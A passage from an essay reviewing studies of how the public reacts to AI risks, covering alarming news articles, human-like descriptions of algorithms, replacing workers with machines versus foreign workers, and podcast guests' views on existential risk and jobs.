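A separate group of 97 people read openly alarming articles, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. These readers came to see AI as worse for society, and the evidence for this change was very strong. They also became less confident in safety testing, but that change is harder to interpret because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and every participant got them in the same order. The comparison between the two wordings doesn't have this problem, since both groups answered the same questions at each stage.

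There was no clear evidence that even the alarming articles changed people's views about losing control. Either a single reading does little to change those views, or the questions didn't detect the change well. Either way, the inconclusive result for human-like wording is weak evidence about whether years of such language could affect people. The alarming articles also left people's expectations about AI replacing workers roughly unchanged, though whether talk of rogue AI draws attention away from other concerns is a separate question.

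Hou and colleagues conclude that what a text claims about AI may matter more than whether it uses human terms. A result from Bigman and colleagues is consistent with this. In their experiment with the most human-like description, some participants read that a hiring algorithm was a mathematical tool, and others read that it formed tastes and opinions like a human being. The second description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage was 52 in both groups. People who saw more prejudice were angrier, but something else about the human-like description seems to have offset this. The researchers suggest that people trust and forgive a machine more readily when it seems human.

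These results count against the idea that making AI look like an agent is enough to alarm people. They don't show whether making it look like an enemy would be. The articles in the newer experiment described AI as thinking and deciding, but not as wanting to hurt anyone. In the Amazon story, the makers' reputation affected outrage far more than a human-like description of the algorithm did, which suggests that people care more about what the people behind a machine are like than about whether it has a mind.

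### Losing jobs to machines and to people

Job loss is probably the most familiar AI harm that nobody intends. Hidalgo and colleagues asked Americans about organisations that cut costs by replacing local workers, and varied who or what replaced them. In one story, a trucking company reduces its costs by 30 percent with either autonomous trucks or temporary foreign drivers. Participants said whether they approved of the change, whether they would ban it and how moral the manager's decision was.

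Participants mostly disapproved less of replacing workers with technology than with foreigners, and were less inclined to ban it. The gap was widest for truck drivers, smaller for technicians at a nuclear power plant and absent for teachers, whom participants strongly opposed replacing with either. Six further stories, set in places such as a hospital, a law firm and a film studio, added younger workers, foreign contractors and a branch abroad as possible replacements. Participants again reacted most mildly to technology, and some of their strongest reactions were to foreign or younger workers on the premises.

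Something other than hostile intent must explain the difference, because no version of these stories has an enemy, so the result doesn't support Gilbert. In every version, the manager wants to save money and the lost jobs are a foreseen side effect. Temporary drivers need wages and don't want to hurt the people they replace. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people may see machines as inevitable or as progress, resent outsiders, or think it more exploitative to profit from low wages than from technology.

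The milder reaction to machines was still negative. To the extent that disapproval and a wish to ban something are signs of alarm, this counts against the reading that people need an enemy to feel alarmed. But the mildness gives some support to the worry that gradual disempowerment will meet too little resistance, because each replacement by a machine may provoke less opposition than giving the same job to another person. However, Hidalgo and colleagues published these results in 2021, before ChatGPT, when an AI that could do a lawyer's clerical work was hypothetical for most people. Their participants also judged what happened to strangers, and office workers whose own jobs are at risk may react differently.

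Guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which often interviews scientists and technologists, also sounded less pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs than about existential risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the guests' arguments. They found that 106 of 209 conclusions about existential risk were pessimistic, compared with 36 of 120 about jobs and 29 of 98 about AI and human relationships.

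This ordering is consistent with the threat of a hostile machine alarming people more than diffuse harm does. But the guests are far from typical of the public, one guest can supply several conclusions, and a person can reach a pessimistic conclusion about the future without feeling much. Some arguments about extinction also don't require an AI that wants to hurt people.

The guests' reasoning also suggests that some people may be calm about AI because they expect its harms to be limited. Koçak and colleagues found that guests disagreed about existential risk and jobs mainly because they made different forecasts or had different beliefs about what causes what. For instance, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they differ on whether the gains will go to a few people, whether the labour market will recover without government help,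 and whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for government action. Someone who expects laid-off workers to find new jobs would have an equally good reason to stay calm if an enemy had caused the lay-offs.
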